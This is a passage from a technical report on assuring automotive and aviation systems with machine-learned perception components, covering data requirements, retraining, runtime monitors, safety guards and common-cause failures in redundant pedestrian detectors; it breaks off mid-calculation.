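The first row describes a hand-coded pedestrian detector quite well, if "specification" means a full account of what counts as a pedestrian. About half the methods are lost before anyone trains a network. The second row shows the part that does belong to machine learning, and it is a heavy loss for verification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everybody is an expert on pedestrians. With a neural network that reviewer has nothing to read. (The percentages count methods and do not measure how much safety each method provides.)

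The first objection is therefore mainly an objection to automating tasks like this one, whatever the technique. This helps the absorption view less than it might seem to, because existing practice grew up around tasks that engineers could specify and would need changing for a hand-coded detector too. In practice, tasks that can't be fully specified and machine learning also occur together. One of Salay and Czarnecki's new requirements, applied at the start of development, is that the team must program a component if a programmed one can acceptably meet the safety requirement. A team that followed this rule would use machine learning for safety only where programming is inadequate, mainly where nobody can write a full specification.

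### What engineers can specify instead

One reply is that a partial specification is still worth having. Engineers cannot say everything about pedestrians, but they can state some things that hold for every image, which no set of examples can do. A limit on height is one such statement. An invariant, meaning a change to the input that should leave the output alone, is another. If g shifts the contents of an image one pixel to the right, then

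F(g(I)) = F(I)

Salay and Czarnecki would use such statements to check the data, guide the training, test the finished network and monitor it on the road.

However, physical limits mostly catch false detections, which are less dangerous than missed people. A height limit can prevent needless braking by rejecting an advertising hoarding that the network took for a person, but it cannot reveal a person the network missed. A rule that people don't vanish between two video frames does better because it would catch the drop from 83 to 26 per cent. But it would also raise a false alarm when someone really does disappear behind a van, and it would not flag a person whom the network misses in every frame.

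Engineers can also ask for more than they need. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but Salay and Czarnecki think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and that radar or laser sensors with ordinary signal processing can meet it. The broader requirement resolves most of the awkward cases, because the person in the bear costume and the wheelchair user are both obstacles, and the figure on the poster is treated the same as the bus shelter. It may be enough for avoiding a collision, but a car also has to predict what the obstacle will do. A bin at the kerb will stay there and a child may step into the road, so a car that cannot tell them apart must either slow down for every bin or risk hitting a child.

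Another approach is to use human performance as the standard instead of defining the task. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes research that bases requirements for machine vision on visual changes that do not affect human performance. If people recognise pedestrians just as well after a certain amount of blur, the network should too. In Salay and Czarnecki's terms this is an invariant, with its range set by experiments on people instead of an engineer's guess. Testers then have a definite requirement to check and do not need to define what a pedestrian is.

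Requiring a network to give the same output when an image is altered works for changes such as blur or lower contrast, but it doesn't cover differences such as a new kind of vehicle. A network that missed someone in the clear image can also satisfy this invariant by missing them in the blurred one, so the team needs a separate requirement for the clear images. The looser demand that a system should perform "better than a human" is even harder to use. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, describe deriving concrete component requirements from that demand as an open issue.

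Manufacturers can also shrink the task. Burton and colleagues describe systems that drive only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and others that stay within mapped areas of a city. These limits reduce the kinds of object to specify, but the car does less. The National Academies add that a car has to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), and if it uses a learned component to recognise fog, that component will sometimes be wrong. A narrow ODD is especially unsuitable for the braking system, because it would exclude the crowded streets where pedestrians are most at risk.

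The remaining reply, and the closest to Leveson's thinking, is to put the requirement on the system. McDermid and Jia find that requirements derived from hazards are often easier to write than requirements for good performance. Their example is a learned program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody can specify the best treatment because doctors disagree about it, but it is easy to write a requirement that forbids sudden large changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, because such changes are dangerous. When McDermid and Jia checked the program, it recommended such a change for 35 per cent of patients, while clinicians had made one for 2.6 per cent.

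The sepsis requirement works because the dose is a number in the program's output, which a few lines of ordinary code can check. With pedestrians, no signal represents one until some component has recognised it. "The car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians" is a good requirement for the car, but somebody still has to turn it into a requirement for the camera network.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes this step as missing from existing safety cases, which argue about either the whole vehicle or the component, and offers a template for connecting the two. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) had already listed what a perception requirement should contain: the poses and activities to recognise, the lighting, clothing and degrees of concealment to expect, and, for each driving situation,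 a detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay. Requirements seem to be less precise in practice. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner said that his field had high-level metrics such as safety and comfort but found it hard to write precise specifications for every function. Another relied on several algorithms working in parallel, because they were unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This reasoning needs evidence that the algorithms fail independently, as the earlier braking calculation also assumed.

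*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) continues work on the link, using almost the same example as this report, a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional braking controller. It separates the safety requirements, the assumptions about the surroundings, and the components, so an engineer can ask whether a near miss came from a bad detector or from a false assumption about, say, the weather. The example runs in a simulator, so the detector can be checked against the pedestrians' true positions, which a real street does not provide.

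*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that would keep the vehicle safe if perception were perfect. A "perception contract" bounds how far the real perception may be from the truth, and the method corrects the perception output so that the vehicle stays safe despite the error. As a simplified example, suppose a reading of 20 metres to the car ahead can occur when the true distance is anywhere from 17 to 23 metres. The controller then has to receive a value that is safe for that whole range. The method doesn't require anyone to define a car in pixels. But it suits quantities such as distance or lane position, where error can be measured in metres. If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, the method has no reading to correct.

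## The second objection: the behaviour comes from data

When nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, developers show the network examples, which take the place of a written specification. The National Academies committee, whose task was to set a research agenda, sees this as a central reason to change the V-model. After one resignation, the committee had ten members, who came from eight universities, IBM and Microsoft. None came from a company that makes cars or aircraft. They describe the field as it was at the end of 2024 and offer their new process as one promising approach that others could replace.

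### Examples instead of a specification

A written requirement covers cases nobody has seen. "Brake for any person in the car's path" applies to someone in a costume the engineers never imagined, but a collection of photographs covers only what is in it. The National Academies conclude that a specification consisting of data is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of image and laser scan. Salay and colleagues recommended specifying the training data and how much of the task they must cover, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) later described this as common practice.

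Between the examples, developers rely on an assumption of smoothness. If the network finds a person at 20 metres and at 30 metres, they assume it will find the same person at 25. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University who sat on the committee, proposes a way to check this. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, takes two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and looks for the number α between 0 and 1 that makes this gap largest:

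| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

Here f is the trained network. The first term is its output at a point between the two examples, and the second is the value on a straight line between its two known outputs. If the largest gap between the two terms is small, the network behaves well between those examples. Blending the pixels of two photographs would give a double exposure instead of a street scene, so Dietterich wants to blend descriptions of the scenes, including where everyone is and how they move. He concedes that the known methods for finding the largest gap may not scale.

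Training also favours common cases over rare ones, because it minimises average error. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained an object detector on a public collection of driving images and tested it on 10,000 others. It found 65.3 per cent of the 24,650 people in the test images. On rainy nights it found 218 of the 375 people, or 58 per cent. Those 375 people made up 1.5 per cent of the total, so missing all of them would have lowered the overall score only to 64.4 per cent. If rainy nights are as rare in the training images, detecting people better on those nights would do just as little to reduce the average error.

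Labels contain errors too. If the person drawing boxes overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes, that pedestrian counts as background, and training penalises the network for correctly detecting them.

A network can learn an accidental correlation in its training data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector might rely on the stripes of a crossing. Held-out images from the same collection would not reveal this, because the people in them stand on crossings too.

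### From a scenario catalogue to data requirements

On the left arm of the V-model, the committee would have the team start by dividing the ODD into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. Each scenario describes the weather, parked vehicles and other road users, and any deliberate attacks on the system that the car must withstand.

The catalogue is supposed to be exhaustive. That is plausible for a warehouse robot, but the committee admits that a car's surroundings are much less predictable. The number of situations also doubles with each two-valued condition added. Herd and colleagues get eight situations from rain, wind and time of day, and ten such conditions would give 1,024.

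Next the team decides which learned components it needs. Camera-based perception typically needs at least three: one to recognise objects, one to raise an alarm at unfamiliar objects, and one to detect that the car has left its ODD. For each component and scenario, the team states how much training data it requires and how the data must vary. The braking team might require examples of pedestrians of all heights, in light and dark clothes, walking and standing, under street lamps and away from them. In Finding 3-4, the National Academies make such data requirements the general rule for specifying ML components, and add that engineers need new tools to specify them this way.

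To decide how much data is enough, the team collects a trial set and plots a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as the training data grows. Engineers can then choose an accuracy target and read off roughly how much data it requires. The committee treats the target as a trade-off among the cost of the data, the errors that remain, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system.

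### One scenario: night and rain

Suppose the scenario is a pedestrian in the car's path at night in the rain. In the earlier calculation for the braking system, the camera and the radar each missed 1 pedestrian in 100, and the team wants the camera to do as well in this scenario. The target applies only to people close enough for braking to matter. (Herd and colleagues' detector missed 42 in 100 on rainy nights, but they counted everyone with a label, near or far.)

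The following learning curve is invented. With 1,000 labelled pedestrians from rainy nights, the network misses 16 per cent. With 4,000 it misses 8 per cent. If this pattern continues, the miss rate m for n pedestrians is

m(n) = 16% × √(1,000/n)

so each halving of the miss rate takes four times as much data. Setting m to 1 per cent gives n = 1,000 × 16² = 256,000 pedestrians.

Ordinary driving would be a slow way to collect examples of people on rainy nights. The 10,000 test images that Herd and colleagues used contained 375. At that rate, the team would need about 6.8 million images to collect 256,000 examples. It would do better to send cars out on wet nights, or to simulate some of the scenes and accept that simulated rain differs from real rain.

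The estimate is also uncertain, because it extrapolates to 64 times as much data as the larger trial used. If each further halving takes five times as much data instead of four, the team needs 500,000 pedestrians. The curve may also flatten before it reaches the target. The committee therefore wants engineers to distinguish errors caused by too little data from those with other causes, such as noisy sensors, inconsistent labels, or a person the camera cannot see. If water on the lens hides people, the team needs a better camera or a wiper rather than more images.

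Another option is to relax the network's target, which reduces the data it needs. If the network may miss 4 per cent of pedestrians, it needs data on only 16,000, but the radar must then miss no more than 1 in 400 to keep the combined miss rate at 1 in 10,000, provided the two fail independently. This arithmetic supports the absorption view, because the data requirement comes from an ordinary calculation about the whole car.

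Machine-learning researchers have long measured such effects. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), for example, studied how training set size, the mix of day and night, and label quality affect the detection of people in traffic. The committee proposes using these measurements to set requirements before the main data collection starts.

During training, developers can give more weight to errors in scenarios where a mistake would do more harm. They also calibrate the network's uncertainty, so that predictions given a 99 per cent probability are right 99 per cent of the time. The car can then slow down when uncertainty is high, to allow time for a clearer view. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data have to resemble what the car will encounter in use.

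### Verification and the unfamiliar

On the right arm of the V, a separate verification team writes its own data requirements and collects its own images. It measures the network's performance in each scenario separately, so that good results in daylight do not obscure bad ones on rainy nights. It can look for accidental correlations by changing an image's background and checking whether the output changes, or by using tools that show which parts of the image influenced the output. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement would suggest that the requirements are sound.

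Testing by scenario requires the team to sort images into the right scenarios. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of sorting errors. Their data included only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found 5 of them. When they mixed in results from clear days to simulate wrong labels, even a small share visibly raised the estimated success rate. A few wrong weather labels distort the estimate most in rare scenarios, where the team most needs a reliable figure.

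The detector for unfamiliar objects is harder to specify. It has to be trained on examples of unfamiliar objects, but the team will usually want to teach the main network to recognise any object it has collected, which makes that object familiar. The committee gets round this by varying known properties, such as the height, colour and speed of vehicles, and by keeping some kinds of object out of training for use in tests. For the detector that notices when the car leaves its ODD, the team tries to "surround" the ODD with examples from outside it, such as fog of increasing thickness.

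Both detectors depend on the training data varying in every important way that future surprises will. According to Finding 3-7, nobody can check this before deployment. This limit is harder to fit into existing practice than the data requirements are, because the right arm of the V is supposed to produce the evidence before release, and some of the evidence for these detectors can come only from cars on the road.

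In the broader Finding 3-8, the committee concludes that today's ML components are not good enough for safety-critical work, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee steady performance in all conditions. It wants developers to redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the ODD. In their summary, the National Academies compare an image classifier that is 97 per cent accurate with the error rate of 1 in a billion that engineers commonly expect of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is per image and the committee gives no unit for the second, but the gap would be large under any sensible unit.

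This demand is hard to reconcile with Finding 3-3, that many of these systems will encounter new things in an open world. If electric scooters can first appear inside the ODD after release, nobody can have verified the network's accuracy on them beforehand. The committee also tells safety engineers to add other sensors and safeguards so that the system reaches the required failure rate with components that cannot reach it alone. An engineer who holds the absorption view would say the same. Finding 3-8 makes more sense as a research goal than as a condition that a braking team could meet today.

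### Why retraining is hard to contain

The remedy in Finding 3-3 is an outer loop of detecting new things, collecting data about them and retraining. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes Dietterich, who adds the step of validating the system again. In the scooter example, someone first has to notice that the cars are handling scooters badly. One team then collects scooter images for training, and another collects them for verification. Developers retrain the network, programmers change the braking software if it assumes that anyone standing upright moves at walking pace, and testing starts again.

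The new network may differ from the old one on images without any scooters. A model with a single parameter shows why. Let f(x) = θx, and choose θ to minimise the sum of squared errors. With two training examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2), the best value is θ = 1, and the model gets both exactly right. After adding a third example, (3, 6), the best value becomes

θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) ≈ 1.64

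The output at x = 1 has changed from 1 to 1.64, although nobody altered that example. A neural network has far more parameters and can often fit a new example while changing its other outputs less. But its outputs still share those parameters, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the old outputs will stay the same. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data, model parameters, system configuration or surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, and call for new methods of managing change.

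Safety engineers already manage change through change-impact analysis, in which they work out what a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Some of the methods that *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews trace these effects through recorded links between parts of the system and parts of its safety case. If a programmer corrects the calculation of stopping distance, the links lead to specific requirements and tests. But if developers add scooters to the training set, engineers following the links must consider the whole network and every claim that depends on it, including the claims about wheelchair users and rainy nights.

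The team therefore has to repeat the tests for all scenarios, and a better score on scooters is little evidence of how the system handles the rest. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with learned models of a machine's surroundings, likewise argues that successful adaptation is no evidence that a model is still safe.

Even on the cases it targets, retraining may solve only part of the problem. Dietterich reports an experiment in which Wang and colleagues altered the movements of other vehicles in a driving simulation to provoke collisions, which rose by 376 per cent. After retraining on the original data and the altered cases, collisions fell to 17.7 per cent of cases. Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds of retraining would achieve.

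Engineers can limit the consequences of retraining by specifying, in a contract, what the network must provide to the rest of the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update that still meets this contract may need only local checks, while one that changes the component's output may invalidate several downstream claims. If the retrained network still delivers boxes around people within the agreed error rates, the evidence for the braking software remains valid. If it now reports scooters as a separate class, programmers have to write and test new rules. But a contract about error rates is statistical, so the team has to rerun the scenario tests to show that the network still meets it.

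### Dietterich's continual redesign

Dietterich's own position goes beyond the committee's loop. He thinks engineers can integrate ML into the standard safety process for known hazards once they have better tools for collecting data, checking how the network behaves between examples and estimating risk. But for unknown hazards, he claims that "design is never finished".

He starts from Leveson's idea of safety as control. In his version, the controller includes the organisations that build and maintain the system and the regulators above them, and the disturbances include budget cuts as well as new kinds of object. These organisations should count anomalies and near misses to detect trouble before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are easy to overlook. If a pedestrian jumps out of the car's way, for example, the car still records that it kept the required two metres away. To recognise the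 danger, the system has to work out what would have happened if the person had not moved.

The claim that design never ends rests on an argument about optimisation. When engineers cut cost, weight and power, they push a design towards the limits of what works against the hazards they know, which leaves it robust to those hazards but fragile against others. Dietterich borrows the idea that a resilient system must be "poised to adapt" from David Woods, a researcher on resilience. Dietterich describes a finished design as one path through a space of possible designs, and wants the whole design process "kept on standby" so that engineers can go back and take another path.

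The braking team would then keep its scenario catalogue, its simulator, its records of rejected sensor layouts, and people who understand them for as long as the cars are on the road. When scooters appear, the right repair might be a radar with a wider view, which the team would miss if it only retrained the model.

This demands more than periodic retraining. Dietterich offers it as a research direction, and gives no example of a company that works this way and no estimate of the cost. His argument also applies to conventional systems, because designs optimised for known hazards are fragile whether or not they contain a neural network. If he is right, makers of conventional systems in changing surroundings should keep their design process open too. The need arises more often with machine learning, because developers use it for tasks in such surroundings.

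### What already has a counterpart

Engineers who hold the absorption view can reply that most of this is familiar. Aircraft designers set the permitted strength of an alloy from tests on many samples, because no theory gives it exactly. Reliability engineers plot failures against hours of testing to see whether a design is improving. Manufacturers already monitor their products in service, document every change, and use the records as evidence that a part is sound.

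Recent proposals for AI systems extend these practices. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) mentions periodic retraining, along with system maintenance and operator training, as something to plan for in advance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and similar machines, calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system. The system does not need recertifying after every observation. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), existing assurance practice already separates changes that maintenance can absorb from those that need renewed evaluation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, also adds planned steps for the learning process, which it calls learning assurance.

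This reply works for the procedure, but to target its tests, a team must judge where the behaviour may have changed, and retraining makes that difficult. Adding one type of vehicle to the training set may alter every parameter in the network, even though it looks like a minor change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* itself warns that adapting a model on field data may weaken constraints that engineers had already validated, and that a better average score is not enough reason to release an update.

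When the National Academies call the scenario-based approach "a fundamental change", they mean a change in how people develop ML systems, though the committee's remark about the V-model suggests a different target. Much of the new work would fall on ML developers, who would have to gather data to meet requirements instead of using whatever data they can find. Dobbe likewise complains that AI developers have not absorbed the lessons of safety engineering.

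The steps differ in how much conventional practice they can draw on.

| Proposed step | Closest conventional counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Hazard analysis and the definition of the ODD | Each scenario also sets a data requirement |
| Data requirements | Component requirements and materials testing | They describe the examples and only indirectly the behaviour |
| Learning curves | Curves of failures against test hours | More data, instead of a corrected design, brings the improvement |
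| Calibrated uncertainty | Error limits for measuring instruments | The component reports its uncertainty about each image |
| Detector for leaving the ODD | Automatic cut-outs, for example below a set speed | The detector infers conditions such as fog and can be wrong |
| Separate verification data | Independent verification teams | The team collects data as well as writing tests |
| Tests for accidental correlations | None for hand-written code, where a reviewer can read which inputs matter | The whole step |
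| Detector for unfamiliar objects | None; ordinary diagnostics check for faults that engineers have listed | The whole step |
| Loop of detection, data collection and retraining | In-service monitoring and change control | Changes become routine, and their effects are hard to confine |

The last row may be the most expensive for the braking team. Once developers have used failures on the verification images to decide what to retrain, a better score on those images may show only that the new network suits them. After a few rounds of retraining, the verification team would have to go out on wet nights again to collect new images.

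## Can the rest of the system catch the component's mistakes?

If other parts of the car caught every dangerous mistake the network made, the braking team could retrain the network as often as they liked, because the car's safety would not depend on the new version. Part of the aviation industry is working towards this arrangement. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for drones, describes how to surround a complex function with simpler parts that keep the aircraft within safe limits. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains the hope that the FAA will accept the surrounding parts as sufficient. Makers could then keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

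### Distrusting the network or assuring it

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International set out the general case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They contrast two ways of making a system with ML components safe. From the "dependability" perspective, engineers trust those components as little as possible and surround them with guards, simpler parts that check or limit what the components do. From the "trustworthy" perspective, engineers try to assure the ML component itself.

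Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that testing alone is not enough to assure a critical component. Engineers also have to understand how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs. They can understand conventional software this way but not a neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. They also want several layers of defence, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

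*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, gives a practical reason to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". To assure a neural network, developers have to restrict what it may do, and they may lose the performance that made it attractive. A nuclear plant has a separate system that shuts down the reactor when conditions become dangerous, and railway signals go to "stop" when equipment fails. With a safety layer like this, a mistake by an AI controller causes an unnecessary shutdown, which is a nuisance but doesn't hurt anyone.

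Bloomfield and Rushby admit that guards are not always enough. In cars and many other systems, a guard can hardly perceive its surroundings without machine learning. Engineers therefore need both perspectives, in proportions that vary by system.

### Switching to a simple backup

A runtime monitor is a separate part that checks an ML component's output or the system's state during use and can override the component. In the simplex architecture, the monitor switches between a complex controller, which may contain a neural network and normally runs the system, and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified by conventional means. The monitor repeatedly calculates whether the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over, and switches to it before it would be too late.

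A taxiing aircraft can illustrate the timing, with invented numbers. Suppose the runway's edge is 10 metres from its centreline, and the aircraft is 6 metres out and drifting outwards at 1 metre per second. The brakes take half a second to respond, which adds 0.5 metres of drift, and then 3 seconds to stop the aircraft, which adds 1.5 metres. The position reading may also be wrong by 1.5 metres. If the monitor orders a stop now, the aircraft will stop 9.5 metres out in the worst case, so the monitor can wait at most another half second.

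At half the speed, the aircraft would drift about 0.6 metres instead of 2 while stopping. Cofer's design therefore includes a "slow" command between "normal" and "halt". Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

Cofer lists four things a monitor can check:

- The inputs, for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly.
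- The network's internal activity, for patterns associated with errors.
- The outputs, for values that are impossible or inconsistent.
- The state of the whole system, such as the aircraft's position on the runway.

Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor that checks the AI's outputs will reject a good decision if it breaks the monitor's simpler rules. A monitor that checks the system's state gives the AI more freedom, because it can let a decision take effect and then check the result. This works only if the state changes slowly enough to leave time for a correction.

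For a system with no other safety function, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that the monitor will detect the problem and hand over to the backup before the system becomes unsafe, that the backup can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the backup from working. None of this concerns how the AI was made, so Winther and Fredriksen would even let it keep learning in service, which the FAA's roadmap leaves to research for now.

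The second claim can fail even when the monitor is perfect. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes simulations of a drone that lands by camera and may lose its vision on the way down. The monitor in these simulations never makes a mistake, but a drone left with only its remaining sensors may still be unable to stay inside its permitted area. The proposed controller therefore plans ahead so that the drone can always abort the landing and fly into open space.

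### Calculating a safe distance

A monitor also needs a definition of danger. For cars, a well-known one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

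d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, and afterwards brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The formula adds up the distance the rear car covers before and during braking, then subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

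For a pedestrian standing in the road, v_f is zero and the last term disappears. With illustrative values of 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) for the car's speed, half a second for the response, 2 m/s² for acceleration and 5 m/s² for braking, the distance is

d = 7 + 0.25 + 22.5 = 29.75 metres

A programmer can write this rule in a few lines and a reviewer can check it, but it assumes that other people behave within stated limits. Someone who runs out from behind a van 10 metres ahead is already too close, so RSS also requires caution where the view is blocked. Leveson's approach might similarly have the car slow down beside parked vehicles.

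The formula cannot compensate for a pedestrian whom no sensor has reported. For that, designers use redundant sensing, as in the earlier calculation with a camera and a radar. Adding a third sensor lets them brake whenever any two of the three agree. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 100 independently, the chance that at least two miss the same person is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. This is worse than the 1 in 10,000 for two sensors that can each trigger the brakes alone, but a false alarm now needs two sensors to be wrong at once.

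### Guards on the taxiway

Taxiing is a common test case for guards because Boeing developed an experimental system for it. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle from a camera image, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another. It aborts after a set number of failures in a row, ten in their model.

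Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the guard on 11,108 images, of which 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed. They sorted positions into five bands and headings into three. The network chose the right position band for 62 per cent of all the images and 66 per cent of those that passed. For headings, the figures were 70 and 76 per cent. When they put these results into a model of the whole system, the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far fell.

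The guard improved accuracy modestly. By the counts in the paper's tables, the network put 3,333 images in the wrong heading band, and the guard rejected 1,143 of them. About two-thirds of the heading errors got through, though some may have been smaller than the guard was designed to detect. The guard also rejected 840 images that the network had classified correctly.

The calculated chance of aborting was very small, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that each new image has the same 17.9 per cent chance of failing the check, whatever happened to the one before. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. But two photographs taken a moment apart in the same fog will probably fail together, so the system could abort much more often than that. Here that would only mean extra stops, but the same assumption in a calculation of missed pedestrians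 could lead engineers to underestimate the danger.

Cofer's demonstration relied mainly on other measurements of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which its monitors estimated using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. The team deliberately trained the network badly, for example on morning images only, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows how the design works but not how often it would fail.

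### When the guard also has to see

A GPS monitor can protect a taxiing aircraft because the runway is fixed and its position is in a database, but no database holds the positions of pedestrians. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a system needs a model of its surroundings to act on, and that in an autonomous vehicle a machine-learning perception system builds this model. From the dependability perspective, nobody can assure that the model is accurate. A guard that uses the same model can reject a dangerous manoeuvre but cannot detect a person who is missing from the model.

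Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that the guard may itself need AI. They ask for AI-based checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". A checker can be more reliable than the main system without being able to replace it, because its task can be easier. The main network has to recognise pedestrians, while a checker for the braking system only has to detect obstacles, the broader requirement that Salay and Czarnecki suggested.

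Winther and Fredriksen think collision avoidance needs only radar or laser sensors and simple rules, not AI, though they say the example is simplified. Such a system would sometimes brake for harmless objects. Automatic emergency braking is already a guard, since it corrects the driver's mistakes. The braking team therefore uses a neural network in the kind of function that Winther and Fredriksen would keep conventional.

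A learned guard can be quite good. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, built one for a version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They calculated the positions and headings from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway. Then they trained a second network to recognise camera images from those states, so that a backup could take over. The training images came from three airports in the morning and at night. The tests were set in the evening and added two new airports.

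They set the guard's threshold to catch 99.5 per cent of dangerous images. The results in clear evening weather were:

| Airport | Used in training | Dangerous images caught | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | Yes | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% | 72.3% |

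At Newark the guard missed nearly four times as many dangerous images as intended. At San Francisco it caught almost all of them, but more than a quarter of all the images were safe ones it flagged as dangerous. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee of catching 99.5 per cent of dangerous images holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. When they reset the threshold with images from the test conditions, the guard caught 99.5 per cent on average. The guard is therefore vulnerable to distribution shift, like the network it protects.

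The TaxiNet results also support the idea that safety is a property of the whole system. Some of TaxiNet's large errors did no harm because the aircraft recovered, while some small ones led it off the runway. A guard trained to detect large errors would have stopped the aircraft in the first case and let it continue in the second.

### How often two detectors fail together

A second detector is useful only if it usually succeeds where the first fails. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether this holds for conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Each version was right in more than 99 per cent of cases, and six never failed.

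Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, far more than independent failures would produce. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. The experiment used students and a single problem. It shows that engineers cannot assume independence merely because separate people did the work, but not that redundancy is useless.

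Detectors can fail together even if neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 90 per cent of pedestrians are easy to detect, and each detector misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, and each detector misses 9.1 per cent of those. Each detector then misses 1 per cent overall. Even if the two fail independently on any given pedestrian, the chance that both miss is

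0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083

This is about 1 in 1,200, eight times the rate that comes from multiplying the two averages.

Separately trained networks may also fail together because developers often train them on the same public images and use similar designs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann found that image-recognition networks with different designs tended to make mistakes on the same images, but networks and people shared errors only slightly more often than chance would predict. An attentive driver may therefore be a more independent check than a second network, but drivers who rely on the system may stop paying attention.

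Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet that differed only in their random starting values, and treated disagreement among them as a warning. In some states all five were confidently wrong, so there was no warning. In others they disagreed although the aircraft was in no danger. The engineer in the interview study expected that several algorithms running in parallel would not miss the same pedestrian, and the errors shared by all five versions give reason to doubt that. But neither study counted how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian, which is the figure the braking team needs.

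Using different kinds of sensor should help more than training another network, because darkness, for example, affects a camera but not a radar. But a parked van can hide a person from both sensors, a power fault can disable both, and faulty braking software can fail to respond to either.

### The braking calculation with shared causes

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more supposedly separate parts for the same reason. Engineers often estimate its effect with a number β, the share of each part's failures that come from a shared cause and so affect every part at once. If each path in the braking system misses a pedestrian with probability p, the chance that both miss is approximately

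βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers misses that happen to coincide. With p at 1 in 100 and β at 10 per cent, this gives

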